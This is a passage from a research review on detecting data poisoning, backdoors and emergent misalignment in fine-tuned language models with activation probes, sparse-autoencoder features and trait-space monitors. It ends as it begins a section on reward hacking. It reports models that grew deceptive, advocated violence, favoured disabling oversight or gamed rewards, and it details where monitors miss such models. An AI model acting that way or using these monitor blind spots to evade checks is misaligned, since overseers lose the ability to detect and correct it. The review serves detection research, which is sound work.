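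This detector measures behaviour, so it could not have found a backdoor that had begun to form but did not yet affect the output. Lelle treats the negative result at 5 examples as correct because that adapter contains no working backdoor, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether the adapter is safe to use as it is. The study did not fit an activation probe, so we don't know whether one could tell this adapter from a clean one.

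The detector can also miss backdoors. When Lelle removed the trigger and every similar phrase from the test set, the AUROC for telling 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones fell from 1.000 to about 0.92. All the adapters it missed had been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Their backdoors worked some of the time, but no phrase left in the test set triggered them.

A wider range of phrases also set off the backdoor as the number of poisoned examples rose. The trigger was a reference to one numbered internet standard. At 20 poisoned examples, references to other standards in the same series worked about half as often as the original, and at 25 they worked 92% as often. This complicates comparing probes across different numbers of examples, because a prompt that belongs among the negatives at 20 may belong among the positives at 25. Keeping the original labels would then count some of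 a probe's correct predictions as false alarms.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 5 examples already gave 58% success, and the backdoor worked nearly every time by 15. A probe test that trained every model on the same 5 examples would therefore compare a model with no backdoor behaviour to one that misbehaves more than half the time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough across model sizes, whereas in Lelle's adapters the larger model needed fewer. Success also depended on the adapter's capacity. With 25 examples, a rank-8 adapter averaged 53% and a rank-16 adapter reached 100%.

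## Emergent misalignment at different shares of harmful training data

In 2025 researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued that humans should be eradicated. This is an example of emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) defines as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the training subject and that does not come from a loss of ability. In backdoor training, the model is trained on the same behaviour that a detector later looks for, whereas here the training data contain only a narrow fault and the
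broad behaviour develops as a side effect.

Two experiments varied the share of harmful examples in the training data. In both, the model's internals had already changed at a share of 5%, while its answers still looked fine. Activations may therefore reveal the problem before answers do, but neither experiment used a linear probe or gave a false-alarm rate for its 5% result, and the tests of the models' answers may have been too insensitive to detect the problem.

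### OpenAI's mixtures

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. One series of datasets mixed insecure code with secure code, and the other mixed subtly wrong health advice with correct advice. Every dataset had 6,000 examples, so one with 5% bad answers contained 300 of them, and one with 25% contained 1,500.

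Because the total number of examples was fixed, the number of bad examples and their share rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The good examples may also counteract the bad ones as well as dilute them. In a model that insecure code had already made misaligned, 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the misalignment score to about 0.1%.

The misalignment score comes from 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it is, and only grades of 4 and 5 count as misaligned. The rubric requires malice or the promotion of something illegal or unethical, so a merely worrying answer does not count. The researchers resample incoherent answers.

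On this measure, misalignment appeared at a 25% share of bad health advice, but insecure code needed a 75% share to produce even a mild effect. At 5%, both series scored zero, but one internal feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", was already clearly more active in both.

### What the persona feature measures

The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, like those that Mahmoud and colleagues used on backdoored models. For an activation h, the autoencoder computes a projection for every feature i,

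p_i = e_i·h + c_i

then keeps the largest few projections and sets the rest to zero. Each surviving value multiplies a vector belonging to its feature, and the sum of these vectors should come out close to h. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features and kept 64 of them at each token. A feature is therefore a linear projection followed by a threshold, and the threshold is set by the 64th largest projection at that token.

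The projection has the same form as a linear probe's score, but its weights come from training the autoencoder, without labels for misalignment, to reconstruct the GPT-4o base model's activations on ordinary pre-training documents. If fine-tuning pushed every activation slightly along e_i, the score of a probe with those weights would rise slightly at every token, but the feature's activation would change only at tokens where the projection exceeded the threshold. As the push grew, the feature's average activation could stay flat for a while and then rise quickly.

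Labels came in later, when the researchers chose which feature to watch. They ranked features by how much their activation rose in nine models trained entirely on bad data. They then steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000, adding each feature's vector to the activations to see which ones made its answers misaligned. The toxic persona came tenth in the ranking and had the strongest effect on behaviour. In pre-training text it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. So the feature that rose at 5% was one they had already selected because it rose at 100%. That is a reasonable way to build an alarm for a known problem, but says less about finding an unknown one. (Ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, still put it 58th out of 2.1 million.)

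*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* obtained a labelled direction for misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by comparing activations on aligned and misaligned responses. Removing this direction from the activations of misaligned models nearly eliminated the behaviour, even in models fine-tuned on other datasets. Using a direction like this to score the models OpenAI trained on data mixtures would have been much closer to a test of a linear probe.

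OpenAI measured how much the feature's average activation over the evaluation prompts changed after fine-tuning. This is a form of change detection that gives one number per model. For unmixed datasets, the number perfectly separated models trained on bad data from models trained on good data. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data scored as misaligned without much activity in the feature, but their answers were also incoherent, and the researchers doubt that this was the same effect. For mixtures with 5% bad data, they reported the rise in activation but no AUROC and no cutoff for flagging a model.

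### Medical advice at five doses

A small exploratory experiment in 2026 examined the same question in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenter trained adapters on medical advice in which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the examples were bad. The examples came from the dataset used in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which had made small models misaligned by training them on bad medical advice.

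To measure internal drift, the experimenter ran the same prompts through each adapter and through a benign one trained only on good medical advice, then computed the cosine distance between their residual streams at layer 12. Cosine distance is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations. The write-up gives the drift only for the two lowest doses, as a share of the drift at full dose. To measure behaviour, language-model judges graded answers to about 400 open-ended questions, and later to a set of prompts optimised to bring out misalignment.

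| Share of bad advice | Drift, relative to full dose | Judges' flags, open-ended questions | Judges' flags, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | almost none | almost none |
| 10% | 45% | almost none | almost none |
| 25% | – | almost none | few |
| 50% | – | almost none | a meaningful share |
| 100% | 100% | a meaningful share | many more |

The early drift is a larger share of the total when measured as an angle. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so 28% of the full distance corresponds to about 53% of the full angle, and 45% to about 67%. If the figures are right, training on data with 5% bad examples turned the activations more than half as far from the benign model's as training on only bad examples did.

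The 5% model's activations did not necessarily move in the same direction as the fully poisoned model's. The write-up describes the 5% model as 28% of the way towards the fully poisoned one, but that figure measures only distance from the benign model. A model that had moved the same distance in a harmless direction would get the same score. Projecting the change onto the line between the benign and fully poisoned models would show how far the 5% model had moved towards the fully poisoned one, and it would take very little extra work.

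### Why drift is not yet a detector

Two models fine-tuned on good data still differ because of the random seed and the order of the examples. Replacing 5% of the good answers with other good answers would also change the model somewhat. If a second benign adapter's distance were, say, 20% of the full-dose distance, most of the 28% would be noise. The three figures rise with dose, which is some evidence for a real effect, but three unrelated numbers would fall in that order one time in six.

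The experiment had only one benign model and used it as the reference, which left none to test for false alarms. If an auditor has N spare benign models and flags any new model that drifts further than all of them, a new benign model has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being flagged. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires 19 spare benign models. Estimating how many harmful models the rule catches would also require several seeds at each dose. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which follows models through training, reports both false alarms and missed harmful models, and includes the plain size of the drift among its baselines.

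An auditor would also need a benign twin as a baseline. The experimenter could train one because the dataset's answers were already sorted into good and bad, but an auditor worried about a few bad examples in a large dataset usually doesn't know which ones to remove.

Even drift well above the noise might show only that the model had learned to give bad medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the changes on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. Drift on a general question can therefore be partly a side effect of learning the narrow task. The model *em bad medical narrow* is a suitable control for medical advice. It was trained on the same bad data and with the same settings as a broadly misaligned model, plus a penalty for departing from the original model's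 output on general, aligned responses, and its misalignment stays within medicine. If the two models drifted equally far on general questions, drift would not be a useful sign of broad misalignment. The control is imperfect because the penalty probably also limits drift on those questions.

### How blunt are the behavioural tests?

The table compares drift, which counts as soon as it is above zero, with the share of answers that a judge considers bad enough to flag. This cutoff can make behaviour appear to lag far behind the activations even when the two change exactly in step. Suppose the harmfulness of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge flags anything 3 or more above the benign average. If full-dose training raises the average by 2.5, the judge flags 31% of answers, a typical rate for a misaligned model organism. A dose that raised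 the average by 28% as much would lead the judge to flag only 1.1% of answers, and a test with 44 answers would produce no flags about 60% of the time. At 45% as much, the judge would flag 3%.

Measures without a cutoff seem to be more sensitive. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three model organisms trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, whose sampled answers were misaligned 27 to 35% of the time. It also tested whether fine-tuning had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one in fixed pairs of answers. This happened in 149 of 150 comparisons, and in 27 of 30 on a separate validation set. The answers came from the medical organism and the researchers had curated the larger set, which partly explains the near-perfect count. Still, the test needs only output probabilities and detects changes far too small to appear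 in a sample of answers. Running it on the low-dose Llama adapters, with benign adapters as controls, would allow a fairer comparison with cosine distance.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. In the Llama experiment, better prompts alone lowered the dose at which the judges flagged a meaningful share of answers from 100% to 50%. An AI agent searched for these prompts. It counted a dose as detected only if two judges each scored the answer at least 10 points below the benign model's. Over 20 prompts, the average dose needed for detection fell from about 91% to 76% in the best round. The prompts that worked tended to offer a choice between specific options, raise the stakes, or give the model an excuse to relax its standards. The search stopped when results plateaued, but an existing set of questions about deception did even better on the 8B model, so the optimised prompts were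 clearly not the best possible.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects of prompting in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned at every share of insecure code up to 90%. When it was instructed to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% at a 20% share and 25.0% at 90%. Some misalignment appeared even at a 5% share.

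These rates are averages over three training seeds per mixture, so they are more reliable than the drift figures. With the coding instruction, the behaviour had nearly levelled off by a 20% share of harmful data. This resembles the early rise in drift more than the late rise in judges' flags, but the models and measures differ, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. With the usual questions alone, even a 90% share appeared to have almost no effect.

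OpenAI measured the persona feature on the same kind of prompts that produced a score of zero. At a 5% share of harmful data, the feature was therefore more active on questions that the model still answered acceptably, which conditional misalignment doesn't explain. Either the internal change was too small to alter the answers, or it altered them in ways that the grader's strict rubric didn't count.

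There is some evidence for the second possibility. When Wang and colleagues tested the code mixtures on a wider set of 179 prompts, the measure of code vulnerabilities rose above its baseline before the measures of broader misbehaviour did. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main test of 44 prompts, but it showed a moderate rise in the persona feature, and separate tests found that it was more deceptive and more willing to disable oversight.

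### Behaviours that a single rate hides

The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues tests how much the usual questions miss. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. Items on the same subject as the training data did not count. The change in each behaviour is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r and r′ are the behaviour's rates before and after fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that the behaviour rose as far as it could.

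Models trained on insecure code or wrong mathematics had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original 2025 study. Yet discrimination rose by 0.18 after training on insecure code, and deception rose by 0.31 after training on wrong mathematics. The models already deceived in 46 to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase, so a Δ of 0.31 is a rise of roughly 9 to 17 percentage points. That is still a large rise to go undetected by the eight questions. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers changed very little, so the test items themselves did not cause the effect.

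When two models had identical rates on the original questions, they could still differ in specific behaviours. The median gap on the behaviour where each pair differed most was 0.28, while sampling noise alone would produce about 0.07. The original questions were better at measuring the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average over all eight behaviours, than at showing which behaviours had changed. A model trained on a small share of harmful data could therefore easily pass them if it had changed in only one or two behaviours.

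This supports the view that behavioural tests are too coarse. It does not show what happens when only 5% of the training data is harmful, because Domingues and colleagues trained each model on a complete harmful dataset and did not vary the share of harmful data. They also used one seed for each combination of model and dataset.

The small Llama models may have had less misbehaviour to detect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. However, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reported emergent misalignment in all nine models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The three studies used different training data and tests, which may partly explain why their results disagree.

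Insensitive tests probably account for much, and possibly all, of the gap in the Llama experiment. New prompts closed about half the distance between the models trained on 5% and 100% harmful data, in a search that stopped early. A cutoff can hide most of the effect of a small share of harmful data even when behaviour doesn't lag, and the drift figures have no noise level for comparison. The OpenAI result is harder to attribute to insensitive tests, because the persona feature has a known effect on behaviour and stayed low in models trained on good data. Even so, it shows at most that the feature changed before the result of one strict test did. To show that activations change first, an experiment would have to set the same false-alarm rate for both kinds of test, using the same group of benign models, and the activation test would have to outperform prompts that resemble the training data.

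## Emergent misalignment followed through training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* measures the amount of training in steps and tests, at checkpoints within each run, whether activations can be used to detect when a model becomes broadly misaligned. Its monitor made few mistakes on new datasets, at least when they resembled the calibration data. But it usually detected misalignment at the same checkpoint where the bad behaviour appeared, not earlier, and how much a model had changed internally poorly predicted how misaligned it had become.

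### Seven directions and a regressor

The monitor starts from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model to show the trait, and five telling it to do the opposite. They paired every system prompt with the same 30 questions, ran the original model on them, and recorded the activation at the last input token in one layer. This gave 150 activations from prompts asking for the trait and 150 from prompts asking for its opposite. The trait's direction d is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, scaled to length 1.

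Each direction is therefore a difference-of-means probe for the kind of system prompt the model has received. This stage does not involve a misaligned model. To choose the layer, the researchers added the directions to the activations and looked for a layer where this strongly changed the model's answers without making them incoherent.

Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain how a neural network learns, and averaged the last-token activations into a single vector h̄. The drift along trait t at checkpoint k is

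Δs_t = (h̄_k − h̄_0)·d_t / |h̄_0|

where h̄_0 comes from the model before fine-tuning. (Dividing by its length makes models comparable, since typical activation sizes differ about 80-fold between them.) Seven numbers now describe each checkpoint as a whole, so this is a form of change detection.

A regressor then turns the seven numbers into a predicted misalignment rate. The researchers fitted one for each model and compared three types. Ridge regression is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, while gradient boosting and random forests combine many decision trees. The distinction matters here because a weighted sum of projections is itself a projection:

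Σ β_t (h̄·d_t) = h̄·(Σ β_t d_t)

The whole monitor is a linear probe on the average activation when it uses ridge regression. The random forest gave the best results, but it combines the seven linear directions nonlinearly.

To label the checkpoints, the researchers had each one answer 72 open-ended questions once, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The misalignment rate is the share of usable answers that score below 30, and a checkpoint is labelled "dangerous" if its rate is above 6%. This measure is coarse because one answer can change the label. If all 72 answers are usable, four scores below 30 give a rate of 5.6% ("safe") and five give 6.9% ("dangerous").

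### Detection on new datasets

The study trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with two passes over 1,000 examples. The calibration data were insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary mathematics problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. The test data were risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and "evil numbers", which are number sequences with sinister associations. Three random seeds for each model and test dataset gave 36 runs with 13 checkpoints each. Of these 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

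The random forest missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and falsely flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the 95% intervals come from resampling whole runs. They were 0.4 to 3.6% for misses and 0.4 to 4.4% for false alarms.

None of the 12 runs trained on evil numbers crossed the 6% misalignment threshold. They supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. All five false alarms came from the other 24 runs, at checkpoints where misalignment was still below 6% but later rose above it. This seems to favour the monitor, since an alarm shortly before a model turns dangerous is hardly a mistake. But most of the safe checkpoints were easy to classify, because they came from the evil numbers runs, where training caused little drift.

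In those 24 runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the behavioural crossing 16 times, earlier 4 times and later 4 times, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. So the monitor gives no consistent advance warning. This is only weak evidence against the idea that activations change before answers do, because the regressor is fitted to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. If activations drift early while the answers are still fine, fitting the regressor on such checkpoints makes it predict a low misalignment rate for early drift. A test of early warning would have to fit the regressor to predict a later checkpoint's misalignment rate from the current activations.

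The test datasets also partly resembled the calibration data. Some of the professional advice was medical, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When the researchers calibrated without bad medical advice and then tested on it, the random forest missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

Another test removed every advice dataset from calibration and evaluated the monitor on advice alone. With a dataset of reckless stories about extreme sports added to the calibration data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 5.3% of safe ones. Without the sports stories, it missed 68%. Qwen and Gemma then had no dangerous checkpoints in their calibration data. The monitor's regressor, a random forest, predicts by averaging the labels it was fitted on, so it could not predict a rate above 6% for those two models. Mistral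 still had 65 dangerous checkpoints from the other datasets, and its monitor missed 1.9%. The seven directions seem to carry over to new subjects better than the regressor does, provided that the regressor was fitted on some dangerous checkpoints of the same model.

### Persona vectors and other baselines

The study's baselines use the same kinds of regressor with simpler inputs. The table shows the main baselines, tested on the same 468 checkpoints. For most of them, it shows the regressor that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints on the test data, which slightly overstates their performance.

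| Input to the regressor | Dangerous missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the weight change, one number | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
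| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. To rebuild their vector for "evil", the trait-space study generated 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses from each model. It kept the coherent pairs that showed the trait, and took the difference in mean response-token activation between the evil and helpful responses. It measured the effect of fine-tuning by how far the model's average activation moved along this direction. Because a persona vector comes from labelled examples, it is much closer to an ordinary probe than the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues picked out of a sparse autoencoder.

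The evil vector detected nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. A random forest on the same input reduced false alarms to 8.4% but raised misses to 14.7%. The comparison may be slightly unfair because the study measured movement along this vector on 20 prompts and trait drift on 115.

The size of the weight change most directly measures how far training has moved the model, but as a single number it is almost useless for detecting misalignment. It works much better when the regressor uses a separate value for each layer. The direction of the change may be more informative than its size. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Fierro and Roger found in 2025 that comparing weight updates with a known misalignment direction can detect emergent misalignment during training, though only in 7-billion-parameter models so far.

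What the seven directions represent matters more than how many there are. When the researchers replaced them with directions for qualities such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. With the honesty direction alone, it missed only 2.8%, although the study gives no false-alarm rate for that version.

The linear version does far worse than the random forest in the table, and a further experiment suggests that much of the gap comes from the cutoff. The researchers trained each model on the reckless sports stories and, separately, on safe stories written for the same prompts. Within each model, ridge regression ranked checkpoints almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000, and always did at least as well as the random forest. But its predicted rates were so far off that, at the 6% cutoff, it flagged all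 45 of Mistral's safe checkpoints and missed all 8 of Qwen's dangerous ones. A linear probe may therefore be enough to identify the worse of two checkpoints of the same model, while the random forest seems to help mainly with deciding whether either is bad enough to act on.

### How often an alarm would be right

Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, which is surely far more than a company would see in ordinary fine-tuning. If a share π of checkpoints is dangerous, the share of alarms that are correct is

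π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the test, 213 of 218 alarms were correct, or 98%.

Suppose that only 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous and the error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 checkpoints, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags about 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 198. Only 98 of the 296 alarms, about a third, are correct. For the evil persona vector, with its 25.5% false-alarm rate, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be correct.

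The result depends heavily on a false-alarm rate that is based on only five checkpoints. The share of correct alarms would be 71% at the low end of that rate's 95% interval and 18% at the high end. The false-alarm rate for entirely harmless runs is even less certain. None of the 12 evil-numbers runs set off an alarm, but even if 22% of harmless runs did, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no alarms in 12 runs.

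Alarms that are right a third of the time seem good enough for choosing which checkpoints get the full behavioural test. A developer would run that test on about 300 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and miss about two dangerous ones. If each alarm stopped the training run instead, two out of three stops would be unnecessary.

### Why drift does not measure the dose

Surprisingly, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation between the final checkpoints of the 48 calibration runs. Drift along it mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Distance along this axis would be a useful measure if it showed how much harmful training a model had received, or at least how badly it would behave.

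The distance a model moves along the axis does not determine how often it is misaligned. Two Llama models both moved about 0.49, but the one trained on insecure code was misaligned 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation was misaligned 29.2% of the time. They differed in how the drift was spread over the seven traits, which is why a regressor with all seven inputs can do better than one with only the distance.

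Harmless training also causes drift. In the sports experiment, training on the safe stories moved Llama 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, and Qwen 65% as far. But across the four models, misalignment was at most 0.5% after the safe stories and between 7.4% and 26.4% after the reckless ones. The random forest's predictions mostly reflected this difference. Its predicted misalignment for the safe runs was 21% of that for the reckless runs in Llama and 39% in Qwen, and no safe run ended above the cutoff. Both conditions used the same prompts, number of examples and settings, so this is good evidence that the monitor detects more than whether a model has been fine-tuned.

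How fast drift grows also depends on the training method. With LoRA it built up over roughly 60 steps, but when the researchers trained all the weights, it had levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start. From then on, its size along the main axis gives almost no indication of how long training has continued.

Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs ranked these fully fine-tuned checkpoints fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.93 for the seven traits. Because 382 of the 468 checkpoints were already dangerous, these scores probably reflect the difference between harmful and harmless datasets more than the difference between early and late training. But at the original cutoff, the random forest missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Lowering the cutoff with hindsight reduced this to 8.9%.

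The study also varied the rank of the adapter from 4 to 128, using three datasets and one seed. Average misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. The main axis of internal drift stayed nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16 and 0.94 between ranks 16 and 128. This stability should help any monitor that relies on fixed directions, but the study doesn't show whether detection got easier, because it doesn't report the monitor's error rates at each rank.

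Rank is also an imperfect measure of dose here. The researchers kept the other adapter settings the same. If those settings include α = 64, the standard multiplier α/r falls from 16 at rank 4 to 0.5 at rank 128, which partly offsets the larger capacity.

### Longer runs, larger models and other starting points

Most of the runs above lasted about 120 steps. To test longer training, the researchers trained for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions, and for 626 steps on risky financial advice. Misalignment on Alpaca stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm that used only distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the Alpaca checkpoints.

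Giving a logistic classifier the number of training steps and the drift per step, as well as the distance, fixed this. The classifier caught every dangerous checkpoint, with no false alarms on Alpaca for three models and a 2.8% false-alarm rate for Gemma. Drift therefore has to be interpreted relative to the amount of training. The results were also very sensitive to the classifier's probability cutoff. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 made the classifier miss 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and lowering it to 0.4 made it flag 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

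Results on larger models were mixed. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and falsely flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the same method missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though its AUROC was 0.83. Ridge regression missed 34.5% of them. A random forest calibrated on runs of that Qwen model missed 16.4% and raised no false alarms.

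The monitor fails on a model that was already misaligned when training began. It measures drift from the start of the run, so any earlier harmful training is part of the baseline. In this test, the monitor never raised an alarm with its original calibration, and recalibrating it gave a poor trade-off between misses and false alarms. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model and trains it further would have the same problem unless they also had the model from before fine-tuning.

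The misalignment rate can also miss misalignment that the test questions don't cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on acceptable answers, such as advice on choosing farm animals by sex. Some of this carried over to people, and the share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On the eight usual questions for emergent misalignment, the same models stayed below 2%. A test of the trait-space monitor that used those eight questions would therefore count an alarm for such a model as false and the absence of one as correct.

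### Does misalignment appear abruptly?

If misalignment appears within a few steps, a monitor that checks every 10 or 50 steps could easily detect nothing at one check and the full behaviour at the next. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp change of this kind in models with rank-1 adapters. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner's team found that the models learned the direction for misalignment over a narrow window of steps, and that the change was visible both in the weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling.

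*An Emergent Mirage* describes how they looked for the change in the weights. A rank-1 adapter is built from single vectors, so one can follow a vector v through training and compare its movement before and after each step t:

cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t)

If v moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. A sudden peak means training has started to move the adapter in a new direction.

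*An Emergent Mirage* repeated this on Qwen 2.5 14B, training on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. A peak appeared near step 200 of the first phase, but none appeared in the later phases. The peaks did not consistently match changes in misaligned behaviour, which makes a turn in the adapter look unreliable as a sign of misalignment. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't rule out an abrupt change in other settings.

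The same experiment at first seemed to show an abrupt recovery. After only 40 examples of safe advice, the model was aligned again, and further risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. A probe applied during the original run could have tracked answer length while appearing to track alignment.

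*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* examined when misalignment appears in larger models. It compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at the same step, and identified the last checkpoint at which their alignment scores did not differ significantly. In the seven runs that became misaligned, this checkpoint fell between steps 8 and 36 of 40. By then the models had learned 93% of the insecure coding task on average. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, at about 39% progress.

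The late onset with insecure code may partly reflect another cutoff, because a rise in misalignment counts as none if it is too small to be significant among 720 sentence completions. The random seed also made a large difference. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. Still, the narrow task and the broad misalignment clearly developed at different times in many runs. A probe fitted to recognise insecure coding could be close to its best performance at a checkpoint where there was no broad misalignment for another probe to detect.

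The amount of training depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. In the study, GPT-4o trained on insecure code with a learning rate of 3% of the default kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task but lost 76.5% of the misalignment.

### Probes on individual responses

The trait-space monitor gives one prediction for a whole checkpoint. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses ordinary linear probes to classify a misaligned model's individual responses as harmful or harmless. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets, covering insecure code and bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice. Each model answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and a judge graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. For the probes, the researchers labelled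 answers graded 3 or higher as harmful.

They averaged each response's activations over its tokens and fitted a logistic regression at each layer they examined. In five-fold cross-validation, AUROC ranged from about 0.75 to 0.95, peaking around layers 32 to 48 of the model's 64 and declining slightly towards the final layers. Probes fitted on one model also scored above chance on every other model, in all 30 combinations. The difference-of-means directions for harm were fairly similar among the medical, financial and sports models, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.81.

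Weckauff and colleagues report neither a text-only classifier nor a test in which the original model reads the same responses, so the probes may be detecting harmful wording. A probe could also do well by recognising question topics if some of the 350 questions are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. This would work on the other models too, because they answered the same questions. Holding out whole topics would be a simple check.

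The researchers also did not vary the amount of training. They trained all six models for one pass through their data with the same adapter settings, and fitted probes only to the finished models. Fitting probes at checkpoints saved during training, and scoring the same responses each time, would show whether harmful responses become easier to separate as they become more common.

Weckauff and colleagues also fitted probes to the models' descriptions of themselves. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose a description of an aligned AI over one of a misaligned AI, although the legal-advice and security-advice models were among the most harmful. Probes for whether a model was describing itself as misaligned had AUROCs above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. But the direction they used was nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful responses, and neither probe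 could reliably detect what the other was trained to detect. In models like these, a probe built from answers to a question about the model itself, like Anthropic's defection probe, might detect how the model describes itself but miss its harmful answers.

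## Reward hacking and misleading answers learned by reinforcement learning

Anthropic left open whether its defection probes would work on a model that became deceptive without backdoor training. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to test this, because it rewards results, and a model may find ways of getting the reward that nobody showed it. Researchers call this reward hacking when the model's method defeats the purpose of the task. Probes have detected reward hacks very accurately, but most of those hacks were also obvious from the model's output. The best-known case in which a probe failed involved subtler errors, and later criticism of that experiment makes it hard to say why the probe failed.

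Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, define a hack as an answer with a high proxy reward R and a low gold reward R*. R is the score used in training, and R* measures whether the answer does what the designer wanted. In their coding experiments, a hack scored at least 0.8 on a flawed set of tests and less than 0.1 on a complete one.

### The dose depends on the behaviour

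In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training examples, so the experimenter does not set the dose directly. Most of the studies here use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

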